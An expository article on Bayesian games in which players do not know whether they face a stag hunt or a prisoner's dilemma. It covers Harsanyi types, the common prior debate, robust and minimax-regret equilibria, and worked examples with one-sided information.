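# Games in Which Players Do Not Know Whether Their Interests Align or Conflict

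## The problem and the tools for analysing it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In its simplest models, everyone knows who the players are, what each of them can do, and what every outcome is worth to each. People often have to act with less information. They may not know whether the other party is a partner they can work with for mutual gain or a rival who gains at their expense. Theorists call such situations games of incomplete information. The economist John Harsanyi (1967) introduced the standard way to analyse them in the first of three linked articles, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*.

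Two neighbouring countries must each decide, in this year's budget, whether to build a new, untested weapon. If the weapon turns out to be mediocre, an edge over an unarmed neighbour is not worth the cost, so each country prefers not to build it as long as the other doesn't. If it is decisive, each country does better by building it whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built it. Osborne (2004), in the textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium*, points out that an arms race can be either of these games, depending on the countries' preferences. Here the budgets close before the test results arrive, so the governments must choose without knowing which game they are in.

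The word "cooperative" has a technical meaning that could mislead. Cooperative game theory studies what groups can achieve when their members can sign binding agreements. Players in the games below cannot make such agreements, so all of these games belong to non-cooperative theory. The scientific background to the Nobel Prize (2005) in economics defines a non-cooperative game by a list of players, the strategies open to each, and the payoffs from every combination of strategies. In what follows, "cooperating" means taking the action that helps the other player, and "defecting" means taking the one that does not.

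### Payoff tables and four basic games

A payoff table lists what each player receives for every combination of actions. Both players choose once, and neither sees the other's choice first. A player's best reply to the other's action is the one that gives the highest payoff against it. When each player's action is a best reply to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, so neither can gain by changing only their own action. Osborne describes equilibrium as requiring that each player choose the best action given a belief about what the other will do, and that this belief be correct. He attributes the correct belief to long experience of playing the same game against ever-changing opponents. This explanation applies better to a shopkeeper who deals with many customers than to two governments facing an untried weapon.

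The table gives one player's payoffs in three games that look the same to both players. The last column leaves out equilibria in which players choose at random.

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Both defect |
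| Chicken | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | One cooperates and the other defects |

The stag hunt is named after a passage by Rousseau about hunters who will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, though each can leave to catch a hare alone. In the two-player game, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates, and defecting is best if the other defects. Both players most want the outcome in which they both cooperate, and the only obstacle is doubt about whether the other will.

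In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects sit in separate cells. If both keep quiet, each serves one year. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other serves four years. If both inform, each serves three. Informing is better for each suspect whatever the other does, so both inform and serve three years instead of one.

In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants to drive on if the other swerves and to swerve if the other drives on. If both drive on, they get the worst outcome in the payoff table.

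Matching pennies does not fit the table, because the players have opposite roles. Each player shows one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the sides match and pays player 2 a dollar if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player always gains exactly what the other loses. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, since the loser would always want to switch. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability.

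Most real conflicts of interest are milder than matching pennies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by acting against the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Someone could easily mistake this sort of conflict for a stag hunt.

As long as everyone knows the payoffs and nobody randomises, only the ranking of outcomes matters in these games. Osborne notes that payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 100, 0 and −2. When players are unsure which game they are in, the size of the payoffs also matters, because they have to weigh a possible gain in one game against a possible loss in another.

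### Harsanyi's step: let chance move first

Before Harsanyi's articles, theorists had no good way to handle players who do not know the payoffs. His example is a pair of firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it expects firm 2's costs to be. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, since that belief affects firm 2's price. Firm 1 must then consider what firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes about firm 2's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi blamed this regress for how little progress the theory had made.

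Harsanyi dealt with this by adding a chance move at the start of the game. Chance draws everything that some player might not know, according to probabilities that all the players know, and each player then sees only part of the result. For the two firms, Harsanyi uses four draws, two for each firm. One determines the firm's costs and finances, and the other determines how much it finds out about its competitor. Each firm sees its own two draws and has to reason about the other firm's.

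After this change, everyone knows the rules, but a player cannot see a move that chance has already made. Morris (2018) illustrates the difference with chess and poker in *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*. In chess, the players know the rules and see every move. In poker, they know the rules and the deck but cannot see each other's cards, which theorists call complete but imperfect information. Harsanyi turned games with unknown payoffs into games like poker. On his approach, the two governments in the weapon case are playing one larger game that opens with a draw neither has seen, although they may feel that they do not know what game they are playing.

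The regress is still there, but a player no longer has to write it down. Each player's beliefs about the other's costs, and about the other's beliefs, can be calculated from the probabilities of the draw. Harsanyi left open whether every possible regress of beliefs about beliefs could fit into such a model. Mertens and Zamir answered that question in 1985 in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*. They built a formal model of the infinite regresses and showed that it yields a game of Harsanyi's kind, and that a game with finitely many states can approximate any such game.

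### Types, priors and Bayesian Nash equilibrium

The *state* determines which payoffs apply, and chance settles it before anyone acts. An *aligned state* is one in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and a *conflict state* is one in which each player gains by acting against the other. The *prior* is the probabilities the players assign to the states before receiving any signal. The *information structure* is the rule that determines which signal each player receives in each state. The rule can be as simple as nobody learning anything, or it can allow for errors in the signals. A player's *type* is everything that player privately knows when choosing, including private motives and signals. Morris compares a type to a hand of cards.

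A player who receives a signal revises the prior by Bayes' rule. Suppose the governments start with a probability of 0.6 that the weapon is mediocre, and one of them receives a report from a laboratory that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the laboratory reports that the weapon is mediocre, that government raises its probability to (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 0.86.

A *plan* assigns an action to every type a player might turn out to be. Given the other player's plan, the expected payoff of action a for a player of type t is

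EU(a | t) = Σ P(state, t′ | t) × u(a, s(t′), state)

Here t′ is the other player's type, s(t′) is the action that the other player's plan assigns to that type, and u is the resulting payoff. P(state, t′ | t) is the joint probability that a player of type t assigns to the state and the opposing type; by Bayes' rule it equals P(state, t, t′) / P(t). The sum runs over every combination of state and opposing type. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no type can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own action.

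*Bayesian Games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) gives an example in which two players in a dispute each choose to fight or yield. Player 2 is stronger than player 1 with probability α and weaker otherwise, and only player 2 knows which. A player who yields gets 0, and a player who fights when the other yields gets 1. If both fight, the stronger player gets 1 and the weaker gets −1.

A strong player 2 always fights, because fighting gives it a payoff of 1 whatever player 1 does. A weak player 2 wants to fight if player 1 yields and to yield if player 1 fights. Player 1 gets −1 from fighting the strong type and 1 from fighting the weak type, whichever action the weak type takes, so its expected payoff from fighting is 1 − 2α. Player 1 therefore fights if α is below one half, and the weak type yields. If α is above one half, player 1 yields, and both types of player 2 fight.

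In that second case the weak player 2 wins by bluffing. She knows that she is weak, but player 1 does not, and player 1 backs down because she might be strong. Analysing the "weak" state on its own would miss this. An equilibrium has to specify an action for every type, including types that chance did not draw, because the other player cannot rule them out. Osborne and Rubinstein therefore treat each type as a separate player who chooses one action. They show that the equilibria are the same if each of the two original players chooses a complete plan before learning anything.

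### The common prior and its critics

Harsanyi's opening draw has one set of probabilities, which all players know, so everyone holds the same beliefs before any private information arrives. This common-prior assumption is a strong one to make about two parties who may be rivals, and it has drawn more criticism than any other part of the framework.

The most famous consequence of assuming a common prior is a theorem Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people share a prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the outset. Each person privately sees one toss. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, they give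 heads probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 on the next toss. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Likewise, two governments with a common prior could not openly and permanently disagree about how likely they are to be rivals, because at least one would revise its estimate after learning the other's.

People do disagree in that way. Aumann conceded that this might be evidence against common priors, but he thought it inconclusive because people may also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

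Aumann defended the common prior assumption more fully in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). He argued that tastes are personal and nobody can sensibly ask an expert what to like, whereas people do ask experts for probabilities and criticise each other for wishful thinking. On this view, two people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so any difference must come from information. He also constructed a zero-sum game in which two players with different priors can each expect to win 3, although whatever one wins the other loses. If priors may differ freely, both sides can expect to gain even in pure conflict, and the theory then excludes very little.

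Not everyone accepts the contrast between tastes and probabilities. In Savage's theory of rational choice, which economists rely on for expected utility, both are personal to the decision maker. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let tastes differ between people but assume that everyone starts with the same probabilities.

The main objection to assuming a common prior is that the assumption can be meaningless, not just implausible. A prior is a belief that someone holds before getting information, and in many situations there was never such a time. Faruk Gul, in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, argues that if the states are only a device for writing down what people now believe about each other's beliefs, then the prior stage is meaningless, and so is the claim that everyone agreed at that stage. Harsanyi had already admitted that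 his model, taken literally, contains a moment when a player exists but does not yet know his own characteristics, and he called that unrealistic.

How much this matters depends on what the players do not know. In the weapon case, there is a time before anyone has run the test, when both governments can read the same engineering reports. If the players do not know whether the neighbouring government is hostile, there may be no earlier time when that government could have turned out either way, and it is much harder to say what a shared prior over its character would mean.

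Two papers answer objections to the common prior assumption. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, restate it as a condition on present beliefs only. In its weaker form, it means that the players do not agree to disagree about the probability of any single event or the expected value of any quantity. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, found that the assumption restricts less than it seems to. If the players' priors in a finite model differ but rule out the same states, then for any finite number of levels of belief about belief, some model with a common prior reproduces those levels exactly. An observer who could question the players only up to a fixed level therefore could not refute a common prior, unless one player excluded something that another thought possible. This makes the assumption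 a tolerable starting point, though it does not show that the assumption is true.

### The two-state game

We use a single numerical example to compare what different players know. Chance draws a stag hunt with probability p and a prisoner's dilemma with probability 1 − p, where p is 0.6 unless stated otherwise. The players then choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The game is symmetric, so one player's payoffs describe both.

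| Own action | Stag hunt, other cooperates | Stag hunt, other defects | Prisoner's dilemma, other cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The two states differ only in the payoff from defecting against a cooperator. It is 2 in the stag hunt and 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, while cooperating with a cooperator gives 3 in both. Defecting is the better reply to a defector in both states, so a player who is certain that the other will defect does not need to know the state. Knowing the state changes a player's best reply only when the other is likely enough to cooperate.

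How people will play depends on the payoffs, the prior and the information structure, meaning what each player learns about the state. A player who learns nothing has two plans, to cooperate or to defect, while a player who learns the state has four, including "cooperate in the stag hunt and defect in the prisoner's dilemma". The equilibria change with the plans each player has, even when the payoffs stay the same.

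The example is deliberately small and assumes that p, all the payoffs and the information structure are common knowledge. Morris complains that economists adopted Harsanyi's method but then returned to unrealistic assumptions of this sort by working with only a handful of types. The complaint is fair and applies here, because a result that holds in the two-state game may depend on the players' certainty about everything except the state.

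### Three kinds of ignorance

"Not knowing whether we are partners or rivals" can describe three different predicaments.

The players may be ignorant about a *shared situation*, in which one fact fixes both players' payoffs and possibly neither knows it. The untested weapon and the two-state game as set out above are both examples. Any information one player has is then relevant to the other's payoffs. A government that saw its neighbour's laboratory report, for instance, would learn something about how much the weapon is worth to itself.

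With ignorance about the *other's motives*, by contrast, each player knows what every outcome is worth to herself but not what it is worth to the other. The two-state game becomes a game of this kind if chance draws the payoff from defecting against a cooperator separately for each player, as either 2 or 4, and each player learns only her own number. One player may then have stag hunt preferences while the other has prisoner's dilemma preferences, which never happens in the original version. The other player's number does not affect one's own payoffs and matters only because it helps to predict what she will do.

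Players can also be unsure what the other knows, even when they are sure of the payoffs. Suppose one government has seen test results showing that the weapon is mediocre, and would gladly refrain from building it if its neighbour also refrained. It does not know whether the neighbour has seen the results. If it suspects that the neighbour has not seen them and will build the weapon to be safe, its own best reply is to build as well. Harsanyi treated this as uncertainty about the other player's options, because only a player who has learned a fact can make their action depend on it.

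Osborne and Rubinstein give an extreme example, a version of Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game. An attack succeeds only if conditions are good and both players attack, and a player loses more from a failed attack than they gain from a successful one. Only player 1 learns whether conditions are good. If they are, player 1's computer automatically notifies player 2's, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has a small probability of being lost. Even after a dozen rounds of confirmation, when both players know that conditions are good, know that the other knows, and so on, neither attacks in the game's only equilibrium.

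## When neither player knows

In the simplest information structure, neither player receives any signal about the state before choosing, as with the two governments and their untested weapon. A plan is then just an action. The players in effect play a single ordinary game, called the *averaged game*, whose payoffs are averages over the states.

The proof takes two lines. With no signals and no private motives, each player has only one type. The other player's action is therefore some fixed b, and the only probabilities left in the expected-payoff formula are those of the prior:

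EU(a | t) = Σ P(state, t′ | t) × u(a, s(t′), state)

= Σ P(state) × u(a, b, state) = ū(a, b)

The last expression depends only on the two actions, so it is one cell of an ordinary payoff table. A pair of actions is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the original game exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of that table. The same holds when players randomise, as Loizou (2015) notes in *Distributionally Robust Game Theory*, because the payoff from a randomised action is also a weighted average and the order of averaging makes no difference.

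This result still holds when both players hear the same news together, because they update their prior and play the averaged game for the new one. It fails when a player has a private signal, since that player can act differently after different signals.

### Solving the two-state game

Only the payoff from defecting against a cooperator depends on the state, and it averages 2p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 2p.

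| Own action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −1 |
| Defect | 4 − 2p | 1 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when 3 is at least 4 − 2p, that is, when p is at least 1/2. Below that, the averaged game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both players defect and get 1 each, even if the actual game is the stag hunt.

If both players cooperate, each gets 3 in either state. At p = 0.6, defecting against a cooperator gains a player 1 with probability 0.4 and loses 1 with probability 0.6. It therefore yields 2.8 on average, which makes the averaged game a stag hunt. A player who knew the game was the prisoner's dilemma would defect to get 4, so cooperation depends on both players staying ignorant until their choices are final. This is one reason why learning which game is being played can do harm.

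This cooperation is fragile. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium for every p, and it is the risk-dominant one. At p = 0.6, a player who abandons mutual cooperation loses 0.2, while a player who abandons mutual defection loses 2. If the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating yields 1 on average and defecting yields 1.9.

More generally, if the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating is the better choice only when q is at least 2/(1 + 2p). At p = 0.6 that is 10/11, so a player has to be about 91 per cent sure that the other will cooperate. Even when both players know that they are in the stag hunt, the threshold is two thirds, and defection is already risk-dominant. Doubt about the state adds to this existing doubt about the other player. The definition of equilibrium does not determine which of the two outcomes the players should expect, but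 small private errors in what they observe can, as a later section explains.

### What the players regret afterwards

In a game with known payoffs, players who are in an equilibrium without randomising have no reason to regret their own action when they see what the other did. When the state is unknown, they may have one. *Regret* is the best payoff a player could have had in the state that turned out to apply, given what the other did, minus the payoff actually received. These are the numbers for a player whose opponent cooperates:

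| Own action | Payoff in stag hunt | Payoff in prisoner's dilemma | Regret in stag hunt | Regret in prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Defect | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

If both players cooperate and the state turns out to be the prisoner's dilemma, each will wish they had defected. Cooperating may still have been the better choice given what they knew. At p = 0.6, the expected regret is 0.4 from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting, and the difference of 0.2 equals the difference in expected payoff. These differences are always equal because the best payoff available in a state does not depend on what the player did. A player with a prior will therefore make the same choice whether they minimise expected regret or maximise expected payoff.

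After mutual defection, neither player regrets their choice in either state. This makes mutual defection an *ex post* equilibrium, meaning it would remain an equilibrium if the players learned the state. Many games have no such equilibrium, so Hyafil and Boutilier (2012) look for a weaker standard in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*. The two-state game does have an *ex post* equilibrium, but it is the bad outcome. Defection is therefore safer when a player is unsure what the other will do, and a player can choose it without estimating p.

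### Common interest and conflict in one game

It is tempting to think of the stag hunt as the cooperative state and the prisoner's dilemma as the competitive one. In fact both states contain some of each. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give a formula that separates the two. If A and B are the payoff tables of players 1 and 2, then

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2)

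Every two-player game splits uniquely into a part in which the players' interests are identical and a part that is zero-sum. The first part gives both players half the sum of their payoffs. The second gives each player half the difference between their own payoff and the other player's.

In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there, and vendor 1 earns $300 and vendor 2 earns $100. Together they would earn $680 if vendor 2 went to the airport instead. Kalai and Kalai split the game into a common-interest part and a zero-sum part. In the common-interest part, each vendor gets $340, half of the $680. In the zero-sum part, vendor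 1 can secure $100 at vendor 2's expense. Adding the two parts gives $440 for vendor 1 and $240 for vendor 2, which Kalai and Kalai propose as the fair outcome. To reach it, vendor 1 earns $600 at the beach and pays $160 to vendor 2, who earns $80 at the airport.

They call this pair of numbers the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, find that when two players know the payoffs and can pay each other, the major theories of bargaining with threats all give this value. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a value for strategic games that equals the coco value in two-person games of incomplete information.

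But the coco value requires binding agreements and side payments, and the players in the two-state game have neither. Their coco value is 3 each for every p, whereas without a contract they get 1 each whenever p is below 1/2. The split still shows where the incentive to defect comes from. In the next table, the first number in each cell is a player's common-interest part and the second is the zero-sum part.

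| Outcome for one player | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Averaged at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 + 0 | 3 + 0 | 3 + 0 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 0.5 + 1.5 | 1.5 + 2.5 | 0.9 + 1.9 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0.5 − 1.5 | 1.5 − 2.5 | 0.9 − 1.9 |
| Both defect | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 |

In the stag hunt, a player who defects from mutual cooperation gives up 2.5 of common interest to gain 1.5 from the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same player gives up 1.5 to gain 2.5. On average, the player gives up 2.1 to gain 1.9, so defecting leaves them slightly worse off.

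The common-interest part of the averaged game is the average of the common-interest parts across states, and the same holds for the zero-sum part. If every state is zero-sum, the averaged game is zero-sum too, so not knowing which game they are in cannot give players with the same prior a common interest.

Averaging can make a conflict disappear, however. Suppose two states are equally likely. In one, player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 when two coins match, and in the other, player 2 wins a dollar from player 1 when they match. Every payoff in the averaged game is then zero, so the players have no conflict until they learn the state. Common interests can cancel in the same way. If both players gain from matching in one state and from mismatching in the other, and the states are equally likely, their average payoffs are the same whatever they do. In the two-state game, neither the conflict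 nor the common interest cancels, because defecting against a cooperator gives an advantage in both states and mutual cooperation gives the highest joint payoff in both.

The best joint payoff in the averaged game can never exceed the average of the best joint payoffs in the separate states, since players who know the state can always ignore it. *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010), an earlier paper, illustrates this with a Vendors example in which the weather varies. The airport always has 80 customers, while the beach has 155 on sunny days, which have probability 0.1, and 30 on cloudy ones. One vendor earns $2 per customer and the other earns 20 cents. If they share a forecast, the more productive vendor goes to whichever location has more customers, and their expected total is $182. Without a forecast, they can expect an average of 42.5 customers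 at the beach, so the best they can do is keep the more productive vendor at the airport and the other at the beach every day, for an expected total of $168.50. In the two-state game, mutual cooperation is jointly best in both states, so not knowing the state doesn't lower the best joint payoff and matters only through its effect on incentives.

### When the players have no single prior

So far the players have been able to assign p a single number. With an untested weapon, they might say only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.6. One cautious rule is to choose the action whose worst expected payoff over that range is highest. Loizou traces this approach to the *robust games* that Aghassi and Bertsimas introduced in 2006, in which players know only that the payoffs lie in some set, and each maximises the worst-case payoff given what the others do. Loizou extends the rule to the worst case over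 a set of probability distributions, such as the range of priors here.

Such cautious players may cooperate more readily in the two-state game than a player with a single prior. Cooperating with a cooperator yields 3 in both states, so doubt about p does not affect it. Defecting against a cooperator yields an expected 4 − 2p, which is lowest at the highest p in the range, where the stag hunt is most likely. If the range is 0.2 to 0.6, the worst expected payoff from defecting is 2.8, so a cautious player cooperates with a cooperator. A player with the single prior 0.4, the middle of the range, would expect 3.2 from defecting and would defect.

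If the range runs from 0 to 1, the worst payoff from defecting against a cooperator is 2, and both players act as if they were certain they were in the stag hunt. A result of Aghassi and Bertsimas, which Loizou extends, covers such cases. If raising the unknown quantity never raises some of a player's payoffs while lowering others, the robust game has the same equilibria as an ordinary game that uses the worst value for each player.

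This caution concerns only the state, so a player who expects the other to defect still defects. Even with the full range, cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. That threshold is lower than the 91 per cent needed at p = 0.6, but mutual defection is still a risk-dominant equilibrium.

The result also depends on which payoff varies. Suppose instead that defecting against a cooperator always gives 3, while mutual cooperation gives 4 in the aligned state and 2 in the conflict state. For a player with a single prior who faces a cooperator, cooperating still beats defecting by 2p − 1, as in the first version. But cooperating now has the uncertain payoff, so a cautious player with a range from 0.2 to 0.6 compares a worst-case expected payoff of 2.4 with a certain 3 and defects. Worst-case reasoning therefore favours whichever action has a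 payoff that depends less on the state, and has no general tendency towards trust or suspicion.

*Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) describes the worst-case rule as an extreme form of ambiguity aversion, the dislike of not knowing the probabilities. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (Liu, 2026) offers another reading of such behaviour. It studies players who share a prior but weigh bad outcomes more heavily than good ones, and shows that their equilibria can also be read as equilibria between players who care only about expected payoffs but hold different beliefs. An observer who sees only the choices may therefore be unable to tell caution from a difference of opinion. In the two-state game, for example, players whose range for p is 0.2 to 0.6 behave just like players who are sure that p is 0.6.

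### Minimax regret

Hyafil and Boutilier propose a different rule for players without probabilities. A player finds the largest regret each action could lead to and chooses the action for which this regret is smallest. A *minimax-regret equilibrium* is a set of plans in which every player does this, given what the others do. Hyafil and Boutilier define it for players who are unsure of each other's types, and prove that every finite game has one if players may randomise. The same calculation works when the state is unknown.

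In the two-state game, players who know nothing about p can sustain cooperation under the worst-case rule, but if they minimize their largest regret, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If the other player is certain to cooperate, both actions have a largest regret of 1. Tossing a coin halves this, because the expected regret is then 0.5 in either state, so the best reply to full cooperation is to cooperate only half the time. The best reply to a less reliable partner is to cooperate even less, and once the partner cooperates no more than two thirds of the time, defecting leaves no regret in either state.

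Konczer (2025), in *Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty*, builds regret into a theory with no common prior. The theory determines each player's strategy and personal prior over the states. In Konczer's *extended equilibrium*, no player can raise their expected payoff, judged by their own prior, by changing strategy, and each player's prior maximizes that player's expected regret. Konczer proves that every finite game of this kind has such an equilibrium, though it may have several.

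In Konczer's main example, an attacker can take a route through the hills or one through a valley, and a defender must choose which to guard. The defender wins if he guards the route the attacker takes. A storm would destroy the attacker's army in the hills whether or not the defender is there, and neither general knows anything about the weather. In equilibrium, the defender guards the hills with probability 0.29 and the attacker takes the hill route with probability 0.59. The defender assigns calm weather a prior probability of 0.71, and the attacker assigns it 0.41. Each general considers the weather that is worse for him more likely, although they have the same information.

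No common prior could produce this behaviour, because the defender would then guard the hills exactly as often as the attacker chose the valley, and here those probabilities are 0.29 and 0.41. The generals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to only 0.88, although one of them must win. Konczer calls the shortfall a "perceived price of uncertainty". Aumann's example of a zero-sum game with different priors shows the opposite error, since both sides expected to win.

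Konczer also proves in the "No Fictional Faith" theorem that a player's prior can put all its weight on one state only if the state is irrelevant to that player, meaning that one action is best in every state. This rules out mutual cooperation in the two-state game. A player who cooperates with a cooperator has regret only in the prisoner's dilemma, so the prior that maximises regret would make the prisoner's dilemma certain, and a player with that prior would defect. The theorem allows mutual defection because the state is irrelevant to a player facing a defector.

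These priors are used to choose an action, not to estimate how likely each state is. The theory therefore suits players who have no evidence about the state, such as generals who have never seen the mountains. But if the two governments had engineering reports that made a mediocre weapon very likely, minimax regret over both states would still lead them to build, and ignoring the reports would be hard to defend.

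### Players who openly disagree

Players may also have definite priors that differ. Suppose player 1 gives the stag hunt probability p₁, player 2 gives it p₂, and both know this. Each calculates expected payoffs from their own prior, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if *both* priors are at least 1/2. The players can therefore cooperate with priors of 0.9 and 0.55, but not with 0.9 and 0.4. The second pair averages 0.65, yet a shared prior of 0.6 would be enough. With a prior of 0.4, player 2 expects 3.2 from defecting against a cooperator and defects. Player 1 foresees this and defects too, while still giving the stag hunt probability 0.9.

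An optimist may therefore defect because the other player is a pessimist, or only because she suspects it. A player with a prior of 0.9 needs to be at least 71 per cent sure that the other will cooperate before cooperating herself, so a 30 per cent chance that the other's prior is below 1/2 is enough to make her defect. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) takes up the harder case in which players disagree publicly and also receive noisy private signals, and examines when such disagreement produces several equilibria.

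## When one player knows and the other does not

Suppose one of the two governments gets its test results before the budget deadline, and the other knows this but cannot see the results. The averaged game no longer applies, because the second government has to predict what its neighbour will do after each possible result.

### Meeting or avoiding

In *An Introduction to Game Theory*, Osborne (2000) gives an example in which two people each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Player 1 prefers Bach and wants to meet player 2. Player 2 prefers Stravinsky and may want either to meet player 1 or to avoid her. Only he knows which. Her payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

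| Player 1's choice | Meet: he picks Bach | Meet: he picks Stravinsky | Avoid: he picks Bach | Avoid: he picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The players' interests align in the "meet" state and conflict in the "avoid" state, which works like matching pennies because player 1 wants to be where player 2 is and he wants to be somewhere else. Her own payoffs are the same in both states, so the state matters to her only because it affects where he goes. In the lecture slides *ECO2030*, Osborne (2018) models her ignorance by giving her the same signal in both states and player 2 a different signal in each.

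Osborne gives each state a probability of one half, but the game is just as easy to solve for any probability m of "meet". Suppose first that player 1 goes to Bach. Player 2 goes to Bach too if he wants to meet her, and to Stravinsky if he wants to avoid her. Her expected payoff is then 2m. If she switched to Stravinsky, she would meet only the player 2 who is trying to avoid her, and her expected payoff would be 1 − m. Bach is a best reply for her when 2m is at least 1 − m, so this is an equilibrium when m is at least 1/3.

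Now suppose she goes to Stravinsky. A player 2 who wants to meet her follows, and one who wants to avoid her goes to Bach. Her expected payoff is m if she stays with Stravinsky and 2(1 − m) if she switches to Bach, so this is an equilibrium only when m is at least 2/3. The required probability is higher because she prefers Bach.

When the probability m that player 2 wants to meet player 1 is below 1/3, no equilibrium has player 1 making a definite choice. At m = 0.2, if player 2 expects her at Bach, he goes to Stravinsky with probability 0.8, so she would rather go to Stravinsky. If he expects her at Stravinsky, he probably goes to Bach, so she would rather go to Bach. In the only equilibrium, she goes to Bach with probability 1/3. A player 2 who wants to meet her goes to Stravinsky, where he is more likely to find her. One who wants to avoid her is indifferent between the concerts and goes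 to Bach with probability 1/(3(1 − m)), or 5/12 at m = 0.2. The overall chance that player 2 is at Bach is then 1/3, which makes her indifferent too.

There are also equilibria that involve randomising when m is above 1/3. For example, when the states are equally likely, one equilibrium has player 1 and a player 2 who wants to meet her each going to Bach with probability 2/3, while a player 2 who wants to avoid her always goes to Stravinsky. Player 1's expected payoff is then 2/3, compared with 1 in the equilibrium where she always goes to Bach.

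In that simpler equilibrium, the players' choices in the "avoid" state are not an equilibrium of the "avoid" table. She is at Bach, he is at Stravinsky, and she would have gone to Stravinsky if she had known. *Game Theory* (2015), an open textbook, makes the general point that players in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium need not be playing a Nash equilibrium of the game they are actually in. The textbook calls an equilibrium *separating* if the informed player acts differently in different states and *pooling* if he always acts the same way. The Bach equilibrium is separating, but player 1 cannot use what his choice reveals because she chooses at the same time.

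A player 2 who wants to avoid her can benefit a lot from her ignorance. In the Bach equilibrium he gets 2, his best possible payoff, because he knows exactly where she will be. If both players knew that the state was "avoid", each would have to randomise and would expect only 2/3. He does best when she thinks he probably wants her company, because when m is below 1/3 he also gets only 2/3, even though she still doesn't know what he wants.

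### The two-state game with one informed player

Now let player 2 learn the state in the two-state game, and let this be common knowledge. In the prisoner's dilemma he defects whatever he expects player 1 to do. In the stag hunt he cooperates if he expects her to cooperate. Player 1 therefore faces, at best, a partner who cooperates with probability p, always in the stag hunt. Her expected payoffs are

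Cooperate: 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

Defect: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

Cooperating is the better choice for player 1 only if p is at least 2/3. At p = 0.6, cooperating gives her 1.4 and defecting gives her 1.6, so she defects. Player 2 therefore defects in both states, and each player gets 1. This is the only equilibrium, even if the players may randomise. When neither player knows the state, the same prior allows an equilibrium in which each gets 3.

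The informed player is worse off for his knowledge even when chance draws the stag hunt. He then knows that cooperation would be best for both of them, and he would cooperate if player 1 did. But she has to choose one action for both states, and she defects because of what he would do in the other one. He therefore has a reason to tell her what he knows, and a later section discusses whether she should believe him.

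When p, the probability of the stag hunt, is above 2/3, there is a separating equilibrium in which player 1 cooperates and player 2 cooperates only in the stag hunt. Player 1's expected payoff is 4p − 1, and player 2's is 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p. The table compares the best equilibrium under the two information structures.

| Prior probability of the stag hunt | Neither knows | Player 2 knows: player 1's payoff | Player 2 knows: player 2's payoff |
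|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1 each | 1 | 1 |
| From 1/2 to just below 2/3 | 3 each | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 or above | 3 each | 4p − 1 | 4 − p |

At p = 0.8, player 2 gets 3.2 on average and player 1 gets 2.2. When the state is the prisoner's dilemma, player 2 gets 4 and player 1 gets −1, whereas each would get 3 if neither knew the state.

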